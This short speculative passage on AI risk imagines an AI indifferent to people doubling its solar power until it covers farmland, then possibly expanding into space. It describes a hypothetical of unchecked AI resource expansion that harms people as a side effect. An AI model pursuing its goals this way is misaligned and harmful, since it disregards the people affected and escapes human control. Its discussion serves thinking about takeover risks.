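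An AI indifferent to people would still care about cost. After eight doublings, it would have run out of land for solar panels, its cheapest power source. It could then build millions of reactors and cool them on an ever hotter planet, or put its next panels in space, where the sun never sets and there is room for another 31 doublings. It might well choose space. That would keep the Earth from boiling, but it probably wouldn't save the people living there, because panels would already have covered their farmland.
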